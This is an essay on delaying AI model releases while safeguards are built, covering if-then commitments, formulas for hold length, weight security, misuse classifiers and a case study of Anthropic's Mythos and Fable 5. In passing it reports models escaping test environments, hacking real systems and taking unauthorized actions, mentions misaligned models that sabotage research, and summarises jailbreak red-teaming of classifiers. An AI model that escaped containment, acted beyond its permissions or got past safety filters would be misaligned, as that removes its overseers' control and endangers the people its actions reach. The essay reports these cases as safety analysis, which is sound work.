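# Delaying the release of AI models instead of building safeguards in advance

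## What holding a model back means, and the case for waiting

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do not have to sell a model as soon as they have trained it. A developer that finds its newest model can help people break into computer networks or make a biological weapon may keep the model back for weeks or months while it builds protections. This is a hold, in which the developer keeps a trained model from general release, meaning release to any customer who signs up, until some condition is met. A hold differs from a training pause, in which the developer stops or postpones training.

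Some people argue that if a developer can always hold back a dangerous model, nobody needs to build protections years ahead against dangers they can only guess at. They say the developer can train the model, see what it does, and do the safety work then. Critics answer that some protections take too long to build this way, or have to be working long before release. To judge between these views, we need to know what holding a model back stops and what continues anyway.

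### The stages of a model's life

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 independent experts contributed, describes how developers build a model. In pretraining, the developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This sets the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Later training refines the model, largely by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and developers usually alternate this training with tests until the results satisfy them. They then combine the model with other software and deploy it inside or outside the company. The steps overlap a good deal in practice, so this order is a simplification.

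| Stage | What the developer does | During a hold |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trains a raw model on a very large body of data | Finished for this model; may be under way for the next |
| Later training | Shapes the model's behaviour | Can continue |
| Testing | Measures what the model can do, dangerous things included | Can continue |
| Internal deployment | Lets its own staff and systems use the model | Continues unless the developer restricts it separately |
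| Limited release | Gives selected outside organisations access | Possible |
| General release | Opens the model to any customer | Stops |

A hold therefore affects only the last row. The weights are already on the company's servers, and staff may be working with the model every day. Anthropic, for instance, used Claude Mythos internally from 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. The post's author thought the delay did more harm than good.

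Internal use matters because developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) report in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, since what a company does with its best model now shapes what it can sell later. A company can therefore hold back one model while work on its successor speeds up.

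A promise to delay "deployment" may or may not cover use by the company's own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that the word "deploy" could usually be read to mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use.

Safeguards, the measures that lower the risk from a model, are also needed at different stages. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. A misuse classifier is a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks or reroutes the dangerous ones. Weight security keeps outsiders, insiders and the model itself from copying the weights. In monitoring, people or other models watch what the model does so they can catch and stop harmful actions. Alignment training tries to make the model pursue the goals its developer intended. Weight security has to work as soon as there are weights worth stealing,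 while a classifier on customer traffic isn't needed until the model has customers.

### If-then commitments

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky helped METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, develop a kind of policy for AI companies that uses delay as a fallback. In September 2024 he explained the approach, under the name "if-then commitments", in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American institute for international affairs. The developer promises that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development" so that the protections are ready in time.

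Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, who would have a substantial chance of success with the model's help, for instance more than 10 percent. In his example, a developer with such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting this help, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If the developer cannot do both, it should not deploy "or even store" the model, which Karnofsky says probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

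So a company that finishes such a model and leaves it on poorly defended servers has already broken the commitment, even if it doesn't sell the model. Holding the model back satisfies the part about customers but not the part about storage.

Early company policies drew the same distinction. As the Carnegie Endowment primer recounts, OpenAI's framework of December 2023 set one level of risk above which it would not deploy a model and a higher one above which it would not develop the model further. Anthropic committed itself to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" whenever its ability to train outran its safety measures. Google DeepMind wrote of putting "further deployment or development" on hold. (Anthropic has since changed course. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced hard commitments with goals that it publishes and grades itself on.)

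These policies were also meant to get companies to prepare early. Karnofsky wanted them to produce roadmaps, so that a company expecting a dangerous capability in N years would know how many people to put on misuse protections and security now. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Chris Painter, METR's policy director, describes the same effect from his work with the companies. Because development halts if the protections are not ready, executives can see that safety work might one day hold up the next model, so they hire for it earlier. Anthropic's first policy also included a safety margin. The company planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and set its warning thresholds about sixfold below the level that worried it, so that training could continue while the tests ran.

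In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) reserves if-then commitments for safeguards that require long preparation or even new inventions. He sees no clear need for a commitment where quick and cheap measures would remove a danger, since the developer can act as soon as the danger looks at all plausible. Under this scheme, a developer resorts to delay when its preparation has run late.

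### The arguments for waiting

A recent and compact statement of the other view appears in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe. It compares two lengths of time. One, $\tau_{\text{capability}}$, is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems. The other, $\tau_{\text{response}}$, is the time that people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. When

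$$\tau_{\text{capability}} < \tau_{\text{response}},$$

changes come faster than responses. It is tempting to conclude that safeguards must then fall behind, but the paper points out that this does not follow, because existing restrictions may already cover a change and because developers can postpone deployment until the response is ready.

Suppose a safeguard takes $L$ months to build and the developer has a head start of $H$ months, meaning it began work that long before the dangerous capability appeared. It then has to hold the model back for $\max(0, L - H)$ months. If the safeguard takes eighteen months, a developer with a twelve-month head start waits six months, and one with no head start waits eighteen. Someone who thinks advance work is unnecessary is claiming that the second developer is as safe as the first and only releases later. That is true only if nothing bad can happen before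 release, nobody else can release the same capability in the meantime, and the developer can wait as long as it takes. The arguments for waiting differ in which of these assumptions they rely on.

The most natural argument for waiting is probably that nobody predicts capabilities well, so early safeguards may guard against the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. The short history of safety policies also partly supports this argument. Early policies referred to autonomous replication, in which a model spreads across the internet and funds itself through fraud. Painter says he now worries more about models that automate AI research, a danger he recalls as missing from the initial policies. Anthropic defined its first safety levels in detail in 2023 but left the later ones largely blank, because it found it hard to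 specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

Google DeepMind makes the fullest case of this kind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper argues that premature safeguards and rules often backfire, and cites the deregulation of American airlines, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. For many risks, it recommends an "observe and mitigate" approach, in which developers release a model in stages, watch for problems, and respond to those that occur. It also proposes deferring work on dangers that no foreseeable model could pose, such as a system that edits its own weights, until there is more evidence about how the capability would arise.

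The same paper, however, says that observing and mitigating is not enough for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. It defers more remote dangers because it assumes approximate continuity, meaning that capabilities do not make large, sudden jumps while computing power and research effort grow smoothly. If that assumption holds and safety research also speeds up, researchers will see a danger coming and have time to prepare. The plan therefore still gives safeguards a head start, though a shorter one.

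A developer that builds no safeguards in advance has to assume that nothing bad will happen before release. The less predictable capabilities are, the weaker that assumption is, because a surprising capability is more likely to emerge in a model that staff are already using. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) treats uncertainty as a reason to act sooner. It urges developers to forecast capabilities, to test models before widespread internal use at the latest, and to avoid developing models that their safeguards cannot handle. Safeguards built on a wrong forecast may still be useful because, as the Carnegie Endowment primer notes, many different dangers call for the same protections, above all strong security for model weights.

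A related argument is that some questions about risk have no good answer until the risky system exists. Perhaps surprisingly, it comes from Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) asks what one would need to know to manage the danger of AI-assisted weapons: which weapons, which kinds of people, how much help, and how to tell which models can give it. Future models provide no examples to study and no incident statistics. He writes that well-grounded answers "may prove intractable until after AI systems that clearly pose the risks" exist. An advocate of waiting can use this argument, since a hold seems to let researchers study the model while the public has no access to it.

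Karnofsky's sentence ends with a warning that by then "the risks may be significant", and he concludes that companies should adopt rough safeguards early and keep revising them. (The article discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.) His premise supports waiting only if, again, a dangerous model can exist and be studied without doing harm. The study must also produce an answer in reasonable time, and some evidence suggests that it may not. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

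I think the strongest argument for waiting is the engineering one, that people build better defences against a model they already have.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* holds that safeguards are much easier to design once it is clear how a capability arises. Testing them also requires a model that already exists, because the usual method is red-teaming, in which a group of people tries to break the model's protections and approves them only if the attempt fails.

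This argument holds only if the developer can wait as long as the work takes. A developer can schedule the work of fitting a known type of filter to a new model, but other safeguards require research. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, nobody can guarantee finding, within any particular time, a way to train a model to refuse harmful requests reliably without refusing nearly everything. A developer that starts such research after finishing the model cannot know how long it will have to delay the release. Each added month also gives thieves more time to steal the weights and rivals more time to catch up.

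Waiting also saves money, because the developer never pays for defences against dangers that fail to appear. The savings can be significant for small firms. Painter mentions frontier companies with fewer than 30 employees, and one person told him that meeting the proposed security requirements might mean halting research and moving the whole team onto security. Karnofsky accepts much of this reasoning. He would reserve costly advance work for threats such as those with a real possibility of causing more than $100 billion in damage, and he counts the benefits lost through delay as a drawback. He also excludes dangers that society could contain after they appear. If a model made fraud easier, for example, early cases might push banks to improve detection before the losses grew too large.

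For the dangers that remain on his list, a developer who doesn't build safeguards in advance is betting that those dangers won't arrive. If one does, the developer has to delay general release, and a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop earns nothing from general release in the meantime. Here too, the developer has to be able to wait as long as it takes.

Finally, waiting keeps a developer's options open, which is valuable when it is unsure how dangerous its model is. A developer can end a hold whenever it likes, but it often cannot take back a release. This is clearest with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, nobody can recall. A company that keeps the weights and sells access can shut that access off, but by then other developers may already have used the model's outputs to train their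 own, a technique called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples.

OpenAI acted on this reasoning in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that raised fears of misuse. It published the smallest version in February and larger ones in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI used the intervals to analyse risks and benefits. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. When it released the largest version, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and acknowledged that motivated people can replicate a language model even if its developer never releases it.

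As that acknowledgement suggests, the argument from reversibility assumes that nobody else releases the same capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes that if only one developer protects its model, an adversary can switch to a less secure one. Similarly, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the benefits and drawbacks of withholding open weights, finds that the lead defenders gain is worth less the faster adversaries find substitutes. If that lead is the only benefit and withholding always has some drawback, the best withholding period shrinks to zero as adversaries find substitutes faster. The paper therefore recommends that decision-makers review their restrictions whenever new foreign weights appear.

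## Which safeguards can be built while a model waits

Delaying a model's release gives the developer time to build safeguards that are needed only once the model has customers. Other safeguards must be finished earlier to prevent harm, some of them before there is a finished model to hold back.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) sort protections by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around it, or the wider world. Sorting them by when they must be in place gives roughly the same order, since a developer works on the data first and the surrounding system last. Weight security, which the paper leaves aside, belongs near the start.

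| Safeguard | Has to work before | Can the developer build it during a hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Pretraining starts | No |
| Weight security | There are weights worth stealing | No |
| Containment and monitoring | The model first acts, in training, tests or staff use | No |
| Refusal training | Customers get access | Yes |
| Misuse classifiers, vetting of users, usage rules | Customers get access | Yes |
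| Outside defences, such as patched software | Attackers get the capability from any source | Partly, at other people's pace |

### Safeguards that can wait for customers

A misuse classifier isn't needed until a model has customers, and because it is separate from the main model, the developer can train, attack and replace it without retraining anything else. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design in which a linear probe, a first check that takes little compute, checks every exchange as the model writes its answer, and a second stage backs it up. The engineering argument for waiting is most convincing here, because a probe reads the model's internal activity, so engineers have to fit it to the particular model and can do that properly only once the model exists.

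Vetting and usage rules are decisions about who may have an account and what they may do with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews the safety policies of twelve companies and credits OpenAI with separating three aims: resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's protections), watching for harmful use, and restricting access to vetted users. A company can work on all three while the model waits.

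Refusal training can also continue during a hold, but it is fragile. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. They also report that attackers can restore dangerous abilities that developers tried to make a model "unlearn". Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data may be more durable, at least for complex scientific knowledge, but it is costly and error-prone. A developer that only sees the need for filtering during a hold has to train another model.

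### Safeguards that cannot wait

Developers have to secure a model's weights early because a thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers. Refusal training stays with the weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary who has them could remove such safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model. Work on these safeguards during a hold therefore protects against misuse by customers but does very little against thieves, and a longer hold gives thieves a better chance of stealing the weights.

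Security measures may be needed even before training ends. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers should in principle protect every stage from the data onwards, although the finished weights are the most likely target. The paper also points out that building a model takes many teams, so many people end up with access to the weights. If a company limits access only after training, all those people will already have had it.

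Some security measures can be put in place quickly. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. But measures like this cannot recover a copy of a model that somebody has already made. Other measures are slow even when they are urgent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would likely take years.

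The safeguards for Security Level 5 take the longest to build. This is the top of a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and a company at that level could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for specially constructed buildings, networks with no outside connection, and AI chips that protect the model's weights even if someone takes over the computer around them. Chip makers need years to develop such features, so an AI developer has to approach them while they are still designing the chip. According to the draft standard, these capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

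Monitoring and containment (limits on what a model can reach) have to work before the model first acts, which is well before release. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments and in some cases hacked real systems, as Johnson (2026) recalls in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. A hold on general release could not have prevented this, because the models were acting inside the companies. Anthropic moved staff to security and containment work only after its own incidents, and it had to pause some training to make room for that work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before going back to its old job.

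It is harder to say whether defences outside the developer can be built while a model waits. If a model is good at breaking into computers, the best protection may be for software makers to fix the flaws it would exploit. The Hacker News (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a Mythos-class model could turn newly disclosed flaws into working attacks in hours, sometimes minutes, when this used to take weeks. Everyone who runs the affected software then has to install the fix faster than that. Delaying release helps by keeping one such model away from attackers while others repair their systems. But the developer doesn't control how fast they work, and their time runs out once any developer releases a model with the same capability.

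### How long a hold has to be

For safeguards that can wait for customers, the earlier formula for the length of a hold helps to show when waiting is enough. $L$ is still the number of months the safeguard takes, but $S$ now stands for the head start and $H$ for the hold that the developer needs:

$$H = \max(0, L - S).$$

Two limits apply. $R$ is the time until others release a similar capability, after which an attacker can simply use their model. $P$ is the longest delay the developer will bear, after which it releases the model whether or not the safeguard is ready. The hold works only if

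$$H \le R \quad \text{and} \quad H \le P.$$

It follows that the developer needs a head start of at least $L$ minus the smaller of $R$ and $P$.

In an invented example, a safeguard takes 8 months to build, rivals will release a similar model in 5, and the developer will wait no more than 3. With no head start, the developer would have to wait the full 8 months for the safeguard. It gives up after 3 and releases the model 5 months before the safeguard is ready. Even if a more patient developer waited past month 5, attackers could get the capability from rivals' models, though the delay would still keep its own product from adding to the harm. With a head start of 6 months, the developer has to wait only 2, which is within both limits. The smallest head start that works is 5 months.

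A model usually needs several safeguards before release, and the one that takes longest to build determines how long the release is delayed. If a vetting system takes six months, finishing a classifier in six weeks doesn't shorten the delay.

Holding a model cannot make up for a late start on weight security or containment, because the harm these safeguards are meant to prevent can happen during the hold. The developer needs to start work on weight security at least $L$ before the first valuable weights exist, and on containment at least $L$ before the model first acts.

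In practice nobody knows $L$ exactly. Suppose it could be 4, 8 or 12 months, each equally likely, so that the average is still 8. With a 6-month head start the developer needs a hold of 0, 2 or 6 months. That averages about 2.7, which looks affordable for a company willing to wait 3. Yet one time in three it needs 6 months and releases the model 3 months too soon. To be safe in every case it needs a head start of 9 months, where the average alone suggested 5. In general the chance that the hold works is

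$$\Pr\big(L \le S + \min(R, P)\big),$$

so a developer should care less about the average than about how bad the slow cases are.

Delays can be very long when a safeguard depends on research. Stelling and colleagues found that when companies discussed protections against losing control of a model, they mostly described open research directions. Anthropic admits that it might not finish applying interpretability techniques, which examine what happens inside a model, to new frontier models before their initial release.

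Head starts also tend to be short. Stelling and colleagues observe that companies commit to "developing" protections rather than specifying them in advance. Anthropic has since published dated goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, but it met one of them, on ambitious "moonshot" research projects, by choosing two projects and starting work in April 2026, so the head start on anything they produce began only then.

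### How long safeguards have taken

Developers rarely publish how long a safeguard took to build. The time between public dates gives a rough estimate, though it can include idle months and leave out earlier work.

The shortest gap began in June 2026 and lasted under three weeks. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model already on general release, identify software vulnerabilities and in one case write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using the model. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 worldwide. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time, and the model returned on 1 July after a government review. According to Anthropic, the more capable Mythos 5, withdrawn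 at the same time, at first returned only for a set of US organisations.

This was a fix for one technique, added to classifiers that Anthropic already had. Anthropic's first full set of such protections took much longer. The company published the first version of the policy in September 2023. In October 2024 it outlined its plans for ASL-3, a package that combined measures against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with stronger security for the weights. *Constitutional Classifiers*, which presents the research behind the filters, appeared in January 2025. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, twenty months after it first published the policy.

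Which of these is $L$ depends on when the work actually began. The period also has to include testing, as well as writing the filter. The ASL-3 deployment report by Anthropic covers large-scale attacks by human testers on earlier versions, automated tests, a bug bounty that paid outsiders to find weaknesses, and checks on how fast the company could respond to a new jailbreak. A reasonable range for classifiers is therefore a few weeks for a narrow repair to well over a year for a new system. The 8 months in the example fall within this range.

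Security at the highest level, SL5, takes far longer to build than a model would wait. The task force behind the SL5 standard began in March 2025 and is aiming for 2028 or 2029. In *Security*, a talk that May, Thiergart (2025) spoke of taking three years to make this level available to American companies and thought the effort was already "about three years late". Once the preparation is complete, the task force wants a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Even after years of preparation, a company would therefore still have to allow six months for the switch before its weights need that protection.

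### Anthropic's pause over its classifiers

In November 2026 a developer found itself short of a safeguard that really can wait until release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson quotes the passage, which gives a condition for ending the pause and no date. (Johnson applies the six weeks in the headline to the release, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, applies them to the training of the next generation.)

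Anthropic tested its protections, found them inadequate and delayed the launches, to its own disadvantage. An advocate of waiting can fairly count this as a success. A classifier is also well suited to being finished while a model waits.

But Anthropic had published its first classifier research almost two years earlier. By January 2026, its second generation of classifiers added only 3.5 percent as much computation as the first and refused just 0.05 percent of requests in ordinary traffic. The company still fell short when its models improved. This suggests that $L$ depends on the model, because attackers gain more from each jailbreak of a more capable one. A filter that was good enough for the previous model may need months of further work, leaving the developer with a much shorter head start.

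Two months before the announcement, Anthropic had handled a milder version of the problem without delaying a release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while the company worked on false positives, the harmless requests that its classifiers wrongly flag. A developer can sometimes release on time with an over-strict filter, which refuses more of its customers' requests until a better filter is ready. This doesn't work if attackers can get past even the strict filter.

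Outsiders cannot easily judge how far short the classifiers fell, because Anthropic both set the standard and judged whether they met it. Stelling and colleagues had found in 2025 that no company specified a measurable threshold for its misuse protections, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Without one, $L$ has no agreed end point, and a developer under pressure can shorten the hold by deciding that the safeguard is finished. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related complaint to Fortune about the earlier pauses, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that the point is for companies to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than to accept a fixed delay. A hold that ends when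 a condition is met fits that idea better than one that ends after six weeks, provided that outsiders can check the condition.

According to the same essay, Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. It had also transferred about 150 product engineers to security work from April, according to Fortune. By November, Nolan reports, it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Extra staff may well shorten $L$, but Anthropic would have had a longer head start if the same people had begun a year earlier.

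### When the next model arrives first

A developer may finish its next model while engineers are still working on safeguards for the last one. The calculations so far don't account for this overlap because they treat each model separately.

Suppose a new model arrives every 4 months, one team builds the safeguards, and each model needs 8 months of new work. The first model waits 8 months. The second arrives in month 4, but the team cannot start on it until month 8 and finishes in month 16, so it waits 12 months. The third waits 16 months. Each model waits 4 months longer than the one before, so the delay will eventually exceed any fixed limit on how long a developer is willing to wait.

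Now suppose that most of the safeguard work carries over from one model to the next, so every model after the first needs only 3 months. The second still waits 7 months because of the backlog, the third waits 6, and from the sixth onwards each model waits 3. The backlog clears only if the team can build a model's safeguards in less time than the company takes to produce another model.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards built for one model can be reused in later ones. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* that Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, was the first in its line to ship with cyber protections that the company had previously reserved for its best models. Later models can thus start with existing safeguards, though the November pause shows that these may not be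 enough for a model more capable than any before it.

A developer can also skip releasing one model and build safeguards only for the next. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August 2026 it had no current plans to release a model called "Model 2", which its staff were using heavily for coding and generating data. Skipping a release leaves fewer models waiting to be released, but the skipped model still needs weight security, containment and monitoring for as long as the company uses it.

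### Whether AI shortens the work

One objection is that AI now helps to build safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that disclosed the pause, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be "among our best tools" for defending against other AI. If a model can write training examples for a classifier, attack the classifier and repair it overnight, $L$ might shrink so far that no developer needs a head start.

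At least some of the work of building classifiers goes faster as models improve. *Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, used automated grading, with written instructions for scoring whether an answer covered enough of the dangerous topics on a list.

But AI also helps rivals build models, so the speed-up is useful only if safeguards gain more from it than capabilities do. Suppose that, in the example, AI makes everybody's technical work three times as fast. $L$ falls from 8 months to about 2.7 and $R$ from 5 to about 1.7, while $P$, which depends on money and customers, stays at 3. A developer with no head start can now wait until its safeguard is ready, but its rivals release the capability a month before then.

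Some of the work is also hard to speed up. People still have to construct secure buildings, manufacture chips and vet staff. Tests also have to run long enough to find flaws. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, testers needed 30 hours to find the first vulnerability in the production system, so a shorter test would have missed it.

A developer that wants help from an unreleased model must let it work inside the company, so containment and monitoring have to be ready first. The SL5 standard includes misaligned models that sabotage research among the threats a company faces. If engineers ask such a model to write the filters that will restrain it, they need an independent way to check them.

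Patching has a different bottleneck. A model may find a flaw and write the fix within hours, but the fix protects nobody until the people who run the software have tested and installed it. They can start before the model's general release only if the developer, or someone it has given early access, tells the software's makers about the flaw.

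## Claude Mythos Preview: what one hold achieved

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave software makers this kind of early warning. It held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, and let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Meanwhile, it built misuse classifiers for the public version. This is the fullest test so far of whether a developer can finish a dangerous model first and do the safety work afterwards.

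| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Days since staff began using the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Opened an early version to its own staff | 0 |
| 7 April | Announced Project Glasswing, a limited release | 42 |
| 16 April | Released Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, with new cyber filters | 51 |
| 22 May | Reported the first Glasswing results | 87 |
| 9 June | Released Claude Fable 5 to everyone | 105 |
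| 7 August | Narrowed Fable 5's biology filter | 164 |

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general release, and said in April that it did not plan to. Fable 5 is a newer model of the same class. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5 and differs only in its safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable 5, which has all the filters on, but Mythos 5 has some of them off and is available only to vetted organisations. The public therefore got a model this capable, with safeguards, 105 days after Mythos Preview was first used internally and 63 days after it was announced. The less guarded version has stayed on hold, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still restricts the latest one to vetted organisations.

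### Why Anthropic held the model back

During training, Anthropic saw early signs that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely, for some assurance that it would not damage the company's systems. Later tests showed that the model could find software flaws that the developers didn't know about and turn many of them into working attacks, with very little human help.

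In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a comparison of how often two Anthropic models turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6, previously the company's best model, did so twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. An outside tester also found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, although the network was small and poorly defended.

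Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes these skills to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. Customers pay for that strength, so Anthropic could not easily remove the dangerous skills and sell the rest. It said it would offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, but it gave no date or measurable standard.

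No written policy forced Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview, and Anthropic noted that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which once contained its if-then commitments. The company later placed even the stronger Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers. A less cautious company with the same policy could have released Mythos Preview in April.

### Building the filters

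When Anthropic announced the hold, it was already using probes, the quick checks on a model's internal activity, to monitor partners' requests. The probes sorted suspicious requests into three groups: those almost always harmful, such as writing a computer worm; those risky but sometimes legitimate, such as writing attack code; and those often harmless, such as looking for flaws. They did not block any requests, because the partners needed the model for this kind of work. For a general release, Anthropic had to block the first group and most of the second, even when skilled people tried to get around the filter.

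Anthropic first tried the new filters on Opus 4.7, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic would use this release to test its guardrails against cyberattacks. A mistake in the filters would do less harm on a weaker model, and Anthropic had also experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training. Security professionals whose work the filters interrupted could apply for an exemption.

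Engineers developing safeguards need traffic from ordinary customers to learn which harmless requests a filter wrongly blocks, and a model on hold has no ordinary customers. This trial got around that problem only because Anthropic had another model to release, whose traffic it could study.

For Fable 5, Anthropic collected examples of harmful cyber requests and answers, then altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. Automated attackers generated more examples, which engineers added to the training data. The engineers gave extra weight to long tasks in which a model works through many steps on its own, because those make large-scale abuse possible. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams onto the problem and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on it.

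The finished system has the same two-stage design as Anthropic's earlier classifiers. If a request appears to involve hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by distillation, Fable 5 does not answer it. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. In one test of attack-writing, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the model had usually started work before the attempt was flagged.

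Rerouting let Anthropic end the hold sooner. When a filter flags a harmless request, the customer still gets a decent answer, so the filter can be much cruder than one that refuses outright. Anthropic acknowledged that it had prioritized robustness and coverage "in order to launch Fable more quickly". It did this most in biology, where it rerouted almost everything. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), holding the model until the filters were much better would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". In the earlier formula, Anthropic reduced $L$ by accepting a less precise safeguard, and much of the burden fell on customers with legitimate work in biology and security.

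### How well outside testers could break them

Before the launch, government bodies, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the filters, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. They mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked tasks. Anthropic reported that outsiders in a paid bug-hunting programme had found none in over 1,000 hours. Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and none got Fable 5 to comply with a harmful one-step request about cyberattacks.

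The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had more success. Within a few hours, its staff found a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete one. These results are compatible with the other partner's, since a filter can block every published jailbreak and still fail against skilled people who invent new ones.

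The institute warned that it had limited time for testing and that its results did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. Its staff were still modifying their attack when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to repair them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. That plan is reasonable for a model on the company's own servers, but it means the hold ended before anyone knew how long the classifiers would last against the best attackers.

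### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Some flaws were fixed before the announcement. Willison looked up one that Anthropic had publicised, in the OpenBSD operating system, and found that the 27-year-old code had a fix dated 25 March.

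In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws. It did not give the total number fixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws while testing the model on one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic published more detail about open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. The table combines figures from its update with figures from its public record, as quoted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security site.

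| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | All | High or critical severity |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model found | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Flaws with a known fix | 97 | 75 |

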